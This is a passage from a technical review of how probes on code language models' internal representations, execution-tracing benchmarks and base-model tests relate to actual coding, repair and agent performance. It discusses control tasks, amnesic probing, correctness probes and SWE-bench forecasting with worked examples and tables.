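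The automatic tense labels used for filtering agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably stayed in the data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a model predicts whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, so it was unrelated to the answer. The model solved the task perfectly, and a probe still detected whether a string contained a "c" with 90.3% accuracy. The probe's accuracy rose only to 91.1% when the "c" was a partial clue to the answer, and reached 100% only when the "c" fully revealed the answer.

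Models with smaller vectors also solved the task, but the probe was worse at finding the "c" in those vectors. A probe score may therefore partly reflect a model's spare capacity. This complicates comparisons between models of different sizes, because the larger model could score higher just by encoding information it does not use.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself, similar to the random-label check that Gorgone and Carcassi used. Its main example is a probe that labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech.

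1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45. "Cat" might become a preposition.
2. Relabel all the sentences, so that each word has the same random label wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's "selectivity".

Grammar doesn't help a probe predict the random labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% with the real labels and 71.2% with the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the second probe was much better at memorising, its extra 0.1 points on the real labels are poor evidence that it found more grammar.

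Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). The same could happen with two code models, so a forecast of which one will do better on practical tasks may depend on whether it uses accuracy or selectivity.

The correction also has a weakness, because random labels may still be easy to recover from the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The control score is probably high because the vectors identify each word, which is enough for a probe to match the word to its random label.

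Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect the probe is taking. For probes on a model's written reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position in the text, to check that the probe isn't just detecting position. All 50 main probes beat this control. But no control task can show whether the model uses the information, because the test doesn't require the model to perform a task.

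### Erasing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from the vectors and checking whether the model got worse. They did this with BERT's ability to predict words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier relies on. For a direction w, the new vector is h − (w·h ÷ w·w)w. If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), the result is (1, −1), which contains nothing along w. A property with several labels needs several directions.
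3. Train another classifier on the new vectors, and repeat until it does at most one point better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Pass the final vectors to the rest of the model and measure how much its predictions suffer.
5. Remove equally many random directions from the original vectors, to see how much damage any removal of that size would do.

The table shows the results for the vectors in BERT's last layer, which have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Its accuracy was so high because the input still contained the word it had to predict.

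| Property | Most common answer (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
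| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for the task. Grammatical role had the lowest probe accuracy of the properties they tested, but removing it hurt BERT's predictions the most. Probes detected phrase boundaries about 84% of the time, yet BERT's predictions improved very slightly when that information was removed.

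The Spearman correlation between probe accuracy and damage in the table is about −0.09. But raw accuracy is a poor measure, because always guessing the most common answer is right 86% of the time for names and 11% for grammatical roles. Scoring each probe by how far it gets from its baseline towards 100% gives a correlation of 0.6. With only six properties, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because they show that a probe can clearly detect something the model doesn't need at that layer.

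Removal experiments have several known weaknesses, most of which Elazar and colleagues acknowledge:

- **They can remove too much.** Erasing grammatical roles took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and random removal on that scale was almost as harmful. Supplying the correct roles again and retraining the final step only brought accuracy back to 73.8%.
- **They can remove too little.** The method erases only what a linear classifier can find. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost just 6 to 13 points, so the model had largely recovered the information.
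- **They don't rank properties fairly.** Properties with more labels lose more dimensions, which does more damage in itself.
- **The answer depends on the input.** When BERT could not see the word it had to predict, erasing the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal.

The altered vectors may also be unlike any the model normally produces, so the model's response to them doesn't necessarily show how it works on ordinary input.

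### Near-perfect probes for syntax

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, combined probes and removal in the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The probes had to tell a Python construct from a decoy that only contains its keyword, for example a real "for" loop from the word "for" in a comment. For 24 constructs, accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% at all 28 of the model's layers.

Wilam then looked for neurons, the individual units within a layer, that were active for the construct but not for the decoy. Setting these neurons to zero should make the model worse at predicting the expected token after real constructs, and affect its predictions after decoys less. Zeroing them should also have a larger effect than zeroing the same number of random neurons.

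Four constructs clearly passed ("import", "try", "while" and "assert"), two were marginal, and "break" failed because zeroing random neurons had twice the effect of zeroing the chosen 362. Even the clear effects were small. For "import", the expected token lost about 5% more of its probability after real imports than after decoys. Where Wilam found fewer than about 20 neurons for a construct, zeroing them had no measurable effect, although the probes still scored above 97%.

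The model may still use those constructs. Wilam thinks the information is spread over many weakly active neurons that the method misses. But the result means that a probe accuracy of 97% is compatible with anything from a clear effect to no effect.

Scores this high would also be nearly useless for ranking models. If the probes for two models are right 98.4% and 98.8% of the time in the long run, the worse model would come out ahead about one time in five when each is tested on 1,000 examples. More test examples would make the ranking more reliable, but if every model can distinguish a loop from a comment almost perfectly, differences in how well they repair software must mostly come from something else. Wilam probed only one model, so how much the scores would vary between models is unknown. INSPECT's counting probes, on which the best models scored 24% to 40%, leave more room for differences.

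The gap between encoding information and using it can also be measured layer by layer. In *From Brewing to Resolution*, Chen and colleagues took the vector that the same Qwen model had computed for a short program, inserted it into a prompt that lacked the code, and ran the remaining layers. On average, a linear probe could decode the program's answer 10.7 layers earlier than the model's remaining layers could.

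In some cases, the model never reached that stage and gave no clear answer. Chen and colleagues took the vector from the layer where the probe first succeeded and inserted it into one of the last few layers. The model then answered correctly in 22% to 38% of these cases, so at least some of the unused information was in a form the model could have used.

### Probes that detect wrong programs

Other researchers probe directly for whether a program is correct. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, gave four models pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one that failed its tests. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal vector for one program from its vector for the other, then found the direction in which these differences varied most. A new program's score is how far its vector extends in that direction.

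This score identified correct programs better than the probability the model assigned to the code or the confidence rating it generated when prompted. One task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama assigned a higher probability to a program that used the odd positions instead, but the internal score ranked the correct program first.

Using the score to choose among several generated programs improved pass@1 on HumanEval by an average of 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for a ranker trained for the purpose. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the improvement was 51.1%, but choosing at random gave 32.5%, so the score accounts for less than half of the improvement.

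The direction may partly reflect style, because each correct program was the benchmark's reference solution and each failing one came from a model. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, note that the original method's best accuracy at picking the correct program out of four was only 41% to 63%, depending on the model and benchmark. They tried 576 configurations and found no single best one. They also built pairs of programs that differed only in one small bug, which should have removed differences of style. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated such pairs well but did not carry over to ranking programs that models had written.

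A probe can predict success before the model has written any code. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used the vector at the end of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at each of 444 programming problems would pass. The AUC was 0.881, and 0.842 after removing the linear effect of prompt length. Prompt length alone reached 0.657. The probe must be detecting something about the problem, most likely how hard it is for the model, because there is no code yet that could contain bugs. Di Cicco didn't check how well the benchmark's own labels of easy, medium and hard predict the same results.

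Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested these two abilities separately. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs per problem, then judge whether each was correct with a single "Yes" or "No". Linear probes on the vector from which the model produced that answer predicted either whether the program was correct or whether the model's verdict was correct. They compared the probes with the model's own confidence, using the probability it gave to "Yes" for the first prediction and to its verdict for the second. The table shows AUCs, where 0.5 is chance, for new problems in the probe's training language and in a different one.

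| Model | What is predicted | Confidence, same language | Probe, same language | Confidence, new language | Probe, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Program correct | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.755 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Verdict correct | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.643 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss | Program correct | 0.696 | 0.859 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss | Verdict correct | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.536 | 0.668 |

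When tested in the language they were trained on, the probes clearly predicted correctness better than the models' confidence did, so the models' vectors contain information about correctness that the models' answers don't reflect. In a new language, the probes lost most of that lead, except on gpt-oss's verdicts.

For Qwen3-Coder, the probe mostly detected hard problems. Its AUC for program correctness was 0.886 over all programs but only 0.553 when comparing programs written for the same problem. A probe given only the problem did just as well overall, at 0.891. The gpt-oss probe was better at comparing programs for the same problem, at 0.772, but this fell to 0.609 in a new language. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend such probes for deciding which problems need checking, but not for choosing between solutions to one problem.

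### When a correlation is enough

Probe results could forecast task performance even if models don't use the information they encode, because a forecast only needs a stable correlation. For example, if more training data made models better at both representing nesting and finding bugs, models that scored higher on a nesting probe would tend to find bugs better, even if none of them used nesting to do so.

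The objection is also weaker before a model is fine-tuned. Ravichander and colleagues showed that a model can encode a property without using it for the task it has learned. Fine-tuning can teach the model to use that property for another task, but they did not determine how often this happens.

A correlation between probe scores and end-task scores can stop holding when something changes one score without changing the other. Training a model on a task that resembles the probe might do this, as Karmakar and Robbes suspected with CodeBERT and the probes for incorrect code. Trying to improve a model by raising its probe score could also do this, because the end-task score would improve only if the model used the information. Steenhoek and colleagues' attempt to direct detectors to risky statements therefore required the detectors to use that information, which a correlation alone could not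 establish.

Campos and colleagues found that whether a probe's correlation holds on a new benchmark depends heavily on what the probe predicts. They trained probes on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, and tested them on BigCodeBench. The probes that predicted whether a verdict was correct fell from 0.699 to 0.480 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.829 to 0.478 for gpt-oss, both slightly worse than guessing. Qwen3-Coder's probe for whether a program was correct still reached 0.656, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself. They attribute this mainly to the probes' ability to recognise difficult problems, which carries over better between benchmarks.

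They also tested whether a probe is more reliable when it reads a part of the vector that causally affects the verdict. They searched for a small part that could be copied from one program's vector into another's to transfer the "Yes" or "No". In the deeper layers of gpt-oss, this worked 91% to 95% of the time. Yet in new languages, a probe on that part predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58. This can happen because the part that determines the model's answer need not contain any sign that the answer is wrong. In two earlier layers, copying worked only 54% to 64% of the time, but the probe did better, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.68.

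For Qwen3-Coder, however, the part of the vector that controlled the verdict was the better predictor. In new languages, a probe on that part had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the whole vector. Finding what a model uses can therefore make a forecast more stable, but the forecast still has to be checked on new data.

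## Narrow coding tests compared with writing code

Tests that grade a model's answers largely avoid the problem of detecting information the model doesn't use. The best-studied of these tests is execution tracing, in which the model works out what a program will do without running it.

Models that trace code better usually write better code, but researchers who checked individual problems found no link between the solutions a model could trace and the problems it could solve.

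### A tracing question

Beger and Dutta (2025), in *CoCoNUT*, asked models to list the lines of a program that run for a given input, in order. This example has the same structure as the one in their prompt:

```
def greet(name):          # 1
    for n in range(3):    # 2
        print(name, n)    # 3
    return name           # 4
```

The correct answer for greet("Ana") is 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 4. The loop runs three times, then execution returns to line 2 a fourth time and the loop ends because there is nothing left to loop over. Line 1 is missing because the prompt's instructions exclude function signatures.

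An answer is correct only if every line matches. For partial credit, Beger and Dutta also computed a similarity score:

similarity = 2M ÷ (length of the answer + length of the true trace)

M is the number of entries that match in unbroken runs. A model that omitted the last check would output 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. Seven entries match, so the similarity is 14/15, or 0.93.

Most of the test uses the reference solutions to HumanEval problems, with 1,083 traces for 161 of the 164 problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, tracing every input correctly for only 47% of the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 41% and GPT-4o for 21%, although GPT-4o was well ahead of both at writing HumanEval solutions.

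Some of these errors have little to do with understanding programs. GPT-4o often listed function signatures despite the instruction not to. In a sample of 90 traces from nine models, about a fifth went wrong at statements such as "else", which Python's tracer doesn't record as a step. A model could follow a program perfectly and still fail because of this convention.

### Tracing and writing the same problems

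Beger and Dutta then checked whether the solutions that are hard to write are also hard to trace. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a general model, because developers of specialised code models may have trained them on material influenced by HumanEval.

1. The model wrote a solution to each problem. It passed the benchmark's basic tests 80.4% of the time.
2. They ranked the problems by how many tests the model's solution failed.
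3. The model traced the reference solution to each problem, and they ranked the problems again by average similarity.
4. They compared the two rankings.

The Spearman correlation was −0.05 when the model reasoned step by step before giving its trace and 0.06 when it answered directly. With a larger set of tests for the written solutions, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.01, respectively.

The failures didn't overlap more than expected either. The model failed to write a solution for 19.6% of all problems. Where tracing failed, that rate was about 20% with step-by-step reasoning and 17% without it, so a tracing failure barely predicted whether the model could write the program.

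The ranking by failed tests is crude because about four-fifths of the problems have no failed tests and so tie. These ties would limit the correlation to about 0.69 even if the 32 or so problems with failed tests were exactly the hardest to trace, but they can't explain a correlation near zero. With 161 problems, a true correlation much above 0.2 is unlikely, though a weak one is still possible.

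Ranking by average similarity can also rate a problem as harder than another on which the model gets fewer traces exactly right. A problem scores 0.93 if the model makes one small mistake in every trace, as in the example above, but 0.90 if it gets nine traces exactly right and one completely wrong.

This is likely because tracing difficulty depends heavily on how long the program runs. When Llama answered directly, it got 82% of the shortest traces (one to three lines) right, but only 19% of those with roughly five to ten lines and 1% of those with roughly ten to 25. A function that adds up a list is easy to write, but tracing it on 100 numbers takes more than 200 steps. A function that depends on one clever formula may be hard to write and have a one-line trace.

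Liu and Jabbarvand (2025), in *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning*, also found that six models predicted the outputs of 1,450 Python programs less accurately with more loop iterations, nested constructs and compound values such as lists. The number of iterations often depends on the input, and a longer input makes a program harder to trace without making it harder to write.

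Beger and Dutta conclude that models lack the human ability to trace code they generate. Their experiment doesn't quite test that, because Llama traced the benchmark's solutions instead of its own. They also tested only one model, which is old by late 2026.

### Comparisons across models

The link looks much stronger when researchers compare whole models, though the earliest evidence for it came with an important exception. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model either predicts a function's output or finds an input that would produce a given output. In one item, a function removes any "a"s from the end of a string and then any "e"s. Given "xxxxaaee", the first step does nothing because the string ends in "e", and the second removes the "e"s. The correct output is therefore "xxxxaa", but GPT-4 answered "xxxx".

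Base models with higher HumanEval scores tended to do better on CRUXEval. The exception was models trained on data generated by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. WizardCoder 34B scored 73.2% on HumanEval, up from 53.7% for Code Llama 34B, the model it was built from, but made no comparable gain on CRUXEval. Phi-1 beat most of the larger models on HumanEval and was among the worst on CRUXEval.

Gu and colleagues suggest that models such as WizardCoder may have been optimised for HumanEval without learning other kinds of reasoning about code. If so, CRUXEval's tracing tasks revealed a weakness that HumanEval's writing tasks missed. But a forecast of WizardCoder's HumanEval score based on CRUXEval would have been far too low.

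Later in 2024, Chen, Li and colleagues introduced REval in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*. It also tests models on what happens during a run. Its four questions are whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has afterwards, which line runs next and what the program outputs.

One item uses a function that finds the largest prime factor of 15 by trying every number from 2 to 15. The question is which line runs after the one that stores a new largest factor. The correct answer is the start of the loop, because the factor just found can only be 3 or 5, which leaves more numbers to try. GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and CodeLlama 34B chose the "return" line at the end.

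Across 15 models, average accuracy on the four questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.772 with HumanEval scores. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Its square, about 0.60 here, is the share of the variation in HumanEval scores that a straight-line fit to average accuracy accounts for. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.92.

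The REval study also scored consistency, where a model gets credit for answering a harder question correctly only if it also answered the easier ones correctly. Consistency correlated at 0.724 with HumanEval and 0.940 with tracing accuracy. The higher correlation is unsurprising because consistency and tracing accuracy are scored from the same answers.

*CoCo-Bench* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest link. Across 15 models, scores for writing code had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with scores for predicting a program's output and 0.84 with scores for finding a suitable input.

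Yin and colleagues conclude from these figures that understanding code significantly enhances a model's ability to write it. The correlations can't establish that, because the models range from one with 1.3 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-mini, and generally stronger models tend to do better at both.

The published scores allow a partial check. Six of the CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder models appear in two versions of the same size, a base version and one trained to follow instructions. In five of the six pairs, the version that was better at predicting outputs was also better at writing code. Size can't explain that, but with only six pairs, chance alone would produce at least five matches about one time in nine. Instruction training may also raise both scores just by teaching a model to answer in the required format.

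### Why models and problems can give different answers

Scores for tracing code and writing code can correlate perfectly across models even when success at one is uncorrelated with success at the other across problems. The table shows four hypothetical models that each try to trace and write solutions to the same 100 problems.

| Model | Traced | Written | Written, of those it traced | Written, of those it didn't trace |
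|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| B | 40 | 60 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| C | 60 | 80 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| D | 80 | 90 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the Spearman correlation across models is 1. But within each model, the last two columns are equal. Model B writes 60% of the programs it can trace and 60% of those it can't, so the correlation across problems is 0.

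Pooling the models' results would hide the difference. Together, the models write 152 of the 200 programs they can trace (76%) and 118 of the 200 they can't (59%). This gap arises only because the stronger models contribute more of the successful traces, so it doesn't show that a given model is more likely to write the programs it can trace.

A buyer needs only the correlation across models, so here they could use the tracing scores to pick the right model. A software developer who already uses model B needs the correlation across problems, and the tracing results would be useless to them. A researcher who wants to know whether tracing skill helps a model write code can't learn this from either correlation. They need an experiment that changes the model's tracing skill and measures the effect on how well it writes code.

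The real evidence doesn't quite match the table, because the results for models and for problems come from different studies. To compare them properly, researchers would need to run Beger and Dutta's experiment on many models.

### Correcting, completing and finding code

A buyer also needs to know whether the end task in a study resembles the work the model will do. Most of the comparisons above use short, self-contained functions, and HumanEval scores did not predict how coding agents ranked in Yu, Bukharin and colleagues' data.

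CoCo-Bench includes a task closer to repair, called code modification (CM). The model gets a description and a faulty program and has to correct the program. In one example, the program should count how often a typist switches to a different key, but it counts how often two neighbouring letters are the same. The fix is to change "==" to "!=".

The correlation between writing code and CM was only 0.36. Yin and colleagues' published scores also give a correlation of about 0.32 between predicting outputs and CM. The output-prediction test ranked the same models almost perfectly on writing code, but it would have been little help to a buyer choosing a model to correct code.

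The CM scores are not very reliable, though. Nearly all are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each model was scored on only about 20 problems, although the benchmark lists 120. With 20 problems, a score of 25% has a sampling error of almost 10 points, and noise like this usually lowers a correlation. GPT-4 also lowers the correlation. It came third at writing code but tied for last at CM with 15%, and without it the correlation rises to 0.53.

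In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) found that even among different kinds of code completion, performance can be weakly related. They identified six kinds from records of how developers use completion tools, then created 1,800 tasks in six languages and tested nine models. They treated each of the 54 combinations of model and language as one case.

The Spearman correlations between kinds of completion ranged from 0.16 to 0.74 and averaged 0.44. The correlation was lowest between using library functions correctly and inferring the purpose of code from its surroundings, and highest between inferring purpose and extending a pattern already present in the code.

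These 54 cases are not independent, since each model appears six times. The correlations also mix differences between models with differences between languages. For example, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 0% on all six kinds of completion in C#, which tends to raise the correlations. Noise lowers them, because each score is based on only 50 tasks.

The differences can still be large enough to affect which model someone buys. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same overall score, 43.5% and 43.3%. But GPT-5.5 led by 51.4% to 32.4% on completing complex syntax, while DeepSeek led by 55.5% to 37.6% on inferring purpose. No single diagnostic score could predict both results, because the two models rank in opposite order on these tasks.

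Easier tests also may not reliably predict how well models find code in practice. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models, which turn text and code into vectors so that a search tool can match them. The simple level consists mainly of traditional code search, such as finding the function that fits a description. A harder level, meant to reflect the work of coding agents, gives the model a real issue and requires it to find the parts of the repository that developers changed to resolve it.

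Zhang and colleagues report that the simple level "only moderately predicts" the harder one. For the 11 models in their main comparison that they didn't train themselves, the published scores on the two levels have a Spearman correlation of about 0.39, which is not clearly different from zero with so few models.

Much of the mismatch comes from SweRankEmbed-Large, which its developers trained to locate the code behind an issue. It ranked ninth of 11 on simple search and first on the harder task. Without it, the correlation is 0.63, so simple search may be a reasonable guide to results on the harder task for models without that training.

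Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on pull requests, which are code changes that developers propose to a project. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a model ranks the right pieces of code near the top of its first ten results.

| Model | Simple search, before → after | Finding code to edit, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66.9 → 58.1 | 17.0 → 26.5 |
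| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 → 59.8 | 18.3 → 30.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.7 → 63.0 | 20.3 → 32.8 |

All three fine-tuned models became worse at simple search and much better at finding the code to edit. Someone who judged them by simple search would have rejected them all. Even the harder level only approximates an agent's work, because current coding agents mostly search a repository with ordinary commands and read files as they go.

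### Training models on execution

If tracing skill helps a model write or repair code, training it on traces should improve those tasks too. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) tested something close to this by building a general framework that turns execution traces into training material and prompts. It found that the trace information did not improve results from fine-tuning or from using more computation on each answer.

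That is evidence against a simple causal link, but not conclusive evidence. The traces may have been in a form that the models couldn't learn from well, and the study recommends looking for better ones. The evidence would be stronger if the training had clearly improved tracing but left code writing unchanged.

Earlier work was more encouraging. According to Beger and Dutta, Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM to reason about execution traces in 2024, and its results improved on HumanEval and another set of small Python problems. Ding and colleagues trained SemCoder on code with tests and traces, and it became better at both writing code and reasoning about execution. But SemCoder's training combined several things, so the gain in writing code may not have come from better tracing. Liu and Jabbarvand also found that its skill at predicting outputs didn't carry over well to longer loops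 and complex data types.

*Every Sample Matters* (2025), which describes the code model Ling-Coder-Lite, reports that improvements on CRUXEval also contributed to better code generation. Better training data could raise both scores, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that changes only the model's skill at tracing code.

Other researchers have given models real execution information, instead of training them to predict it, to test whether knowing what a program did helps a model repair it, even if the model couldn't have worked that out itself. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026), models tried to fix their own failed programs. They were less likely to resubmit the same code when given an execution trace. But on LiveCodeBench's competition problems, accuracy was 51.7% without traces, 52.1% with one trace and 50.9% with all of them.

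The paper's explanation is that many of these programs correctly implement the model's plan, but the plan is wrong. For instance, a trace can show that a program sorts a list correctly without revealing that the problem didn't call for sorting. If this is right, perfect tracing would help with errors in implementing a plan but do little to correct a bad plan.

Even running the code may add little for some repairs. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compared repair agents that could execute code with agents that could not, and both located the bug more than 95% of the time. Execution could not have improved that rate much, so the result may not hold for bugs that are harder to locate.

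## Forecasting coding agents from untuned base models

A laboratory building a coding agent has to choose a base model before paying for post-training, and only finds out afterwards how good the choice was. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, published three probes for making this choice. The probes ranked ten base models in nearly the same order as the scores on SWE-bench Verified of the agents built from them.

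This is strong evidence that tests of a base model can predict performance on a practical task. But the probes are parts of the agent's task, so they reveal little about which skills a model has. Some tests unrelated to code predicted the ranking about as well.

### Running a base model as an agent

Yu and colleagues tested six base models directly on the end task, SWE-bench Verified. Five solved no problems, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose post-trained version solves 80.6% of them. The sixth, Qwen 3.5 35B, solved 20.2%, but it ranks fourth of the six after post-training.

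An agent has to issue commands in an exact format and respond to the results over many steps. Base models only continue text, so most of them fail before their coding ability matters. Yu and colleagues think Qwen probably did better because it was more familiar with the format rather than better at coding.

These failures depend partly on the software around the model. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented the job as a text log for the model to continue, starting with the first few steps of another agent's run. They gave a single hint if the model repeated itself or tried to submit without editing anything. With this setup, six base models solved 7.1% to 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt, with Qwen 3.5 35B at 34.2%. The models ranked in the same order after each received the same light fine-tuning, which is much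 less than full post-training.

So base models can do some of an agent's work if they get help with the format. Companies have also used signals that take less compute to measure. According to Qin, Huang and colleagues, Cursor, which makes a code editor, chose the base model for its Composer 2 agent partly by how much probability each candidate assigned to existing code.

### The decisive step

Yu and colleagues start from successful runs by three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3). In each run they find the decisive step, which is the first edit after which the project's tests pass:

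T* = the smallest T in C for which V(P≤T) = 1

C is the set of steps that change code, P≤T is the combined effect of all edits up to step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

A short issue from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI reprinted in its audit of the benchmark, is an example. Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break because its rule for valid names ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix was to use `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the string. The rule appeared twice, once for ASCII names and once for Unicode names. The run below is invented and assumes that the tests check both.

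| Step | Action | Tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the file that contains the rules | Fail |
| 2 | Confirm that a name with a line break is valid | Fail |
| 3 | Change `$` to `\Z` in the ASCII rule | Fail |
| 4 | Change `$` to `\Z` in the Unicode rule | Pass |
| 5 | Add a comment that explains the change | Pass |

Steps 3, 4 and 5 change code, and step 4 is decisive. Each probe gives the base model the issue and the first three steps, then tests it on what comes next. Here step 3 reveals most of the answer, so the probes would partly measure how well the model continues a pattern.

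Yu and colleagues use binary search to find the first edit that passes the tests, because it is faster than running the tests after every edit. They test an edit in the middle of the run, discard the half that can't contain the change from failing to passing, and repeat. This is reliable only if no later edit breaks the tests again.

### Three probes on one issue

The first probe, Decisive-Action BPB, is the bits-per-byte score of the action at the decisive step, and lower is better. It leaves out the fixed formatting around a command, so unfamiliar brackets and labels don't worsen a model's score. On runs from SWE-Bench Pro, Qwen 3.5 35B scored 0.092 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano scored 0.149. If the edit in step 4 were 200 bytes long, a score of 0.092 would correspond to 18.4 bits, or a probability of about one in 350,000, and 0.149 to 29.8 bits, or about one in 930 million. Neither model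 would be likely to write that exact edit, but it is about 2,700 times as probable at Qwen's score as at Nemotron's.

But an edit that used `\z` instead of `\Z` might get almost the same score, even though Python rejected `\z` as an error at the time.

The second probe, Patch MCQ, addresses this with a multiple-choice test. The base model gets the same history and four possible edits, one of which is the decisive action. The other three come from other models, and each fails the tests when applied at the same point. In the main version, the model can write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers.

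Models often favour a particular letter regardless of the content, so Yu and colleagues present the options in four orders. Each option appears once under each letter, and they average its probability:

average for an option = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) ÷ 4

The table shows invented probabilities for the Django issue. The wrong options use `\z`, delete the `$`, or change the sign-up form instead of the rule.

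| Letter of the right edit | Right edit | Uses `\z` | Deletes `$` | Changes the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

With the first order alone, the model would choose the edit with `\z`, labelled A, but the average across orders favours the right edit. A model's final score is the share of questions it answers correctly, and random guessing scores 25%. On the real questions, using a single order lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and swapped the ranks of the top two models.

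For the third probe, prefix-conditioned pass@K, the base model writes its own continuation from the point just before the decisive step. It gets K attempts of up to three steps each:

pass@K = runs with at least one continuation that passes the tests ÷ all runs

Any working fix counts, such as a separate check that rejects line breaks. More attempts raise the score quickly. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts and an 81% chance in 32.

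The base model still needs help to produce commands. The software adds a line stating that the investigation is complete and asking for one edit, then writes the first few characters of the command. In a small trial, supplying those characters raised the share of usable commands from 27% to 50%. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the score as a property of the model and the software together.

### Results for ten base models

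Yu and colleagues took the runs for their main results from DeepSWE, a separate benchmark with newly written tasks in several programming languages. They used published figures, where these existed, for the finished agents' pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified. BPB's Spearman correlation of 0.964 comes from the DeepSWE runs. The correlation was 0.867 for Patch MCQ and 0.951 for pass@32, and the table shows the scores behind these two.

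| Base model | Patch MCQ (%) | pass@32 (%) | SWE-bench Verified after post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.3 | 45.8 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2 | 40.0 | 79.0 |
| Hy3 Preview | 50.8 | 26.7 | 78.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.5 | 21.7 | 71.3 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 46.1 | 26.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 38.8 | 25.0 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron Super | 41.2 | 14.2 | 60.5 |
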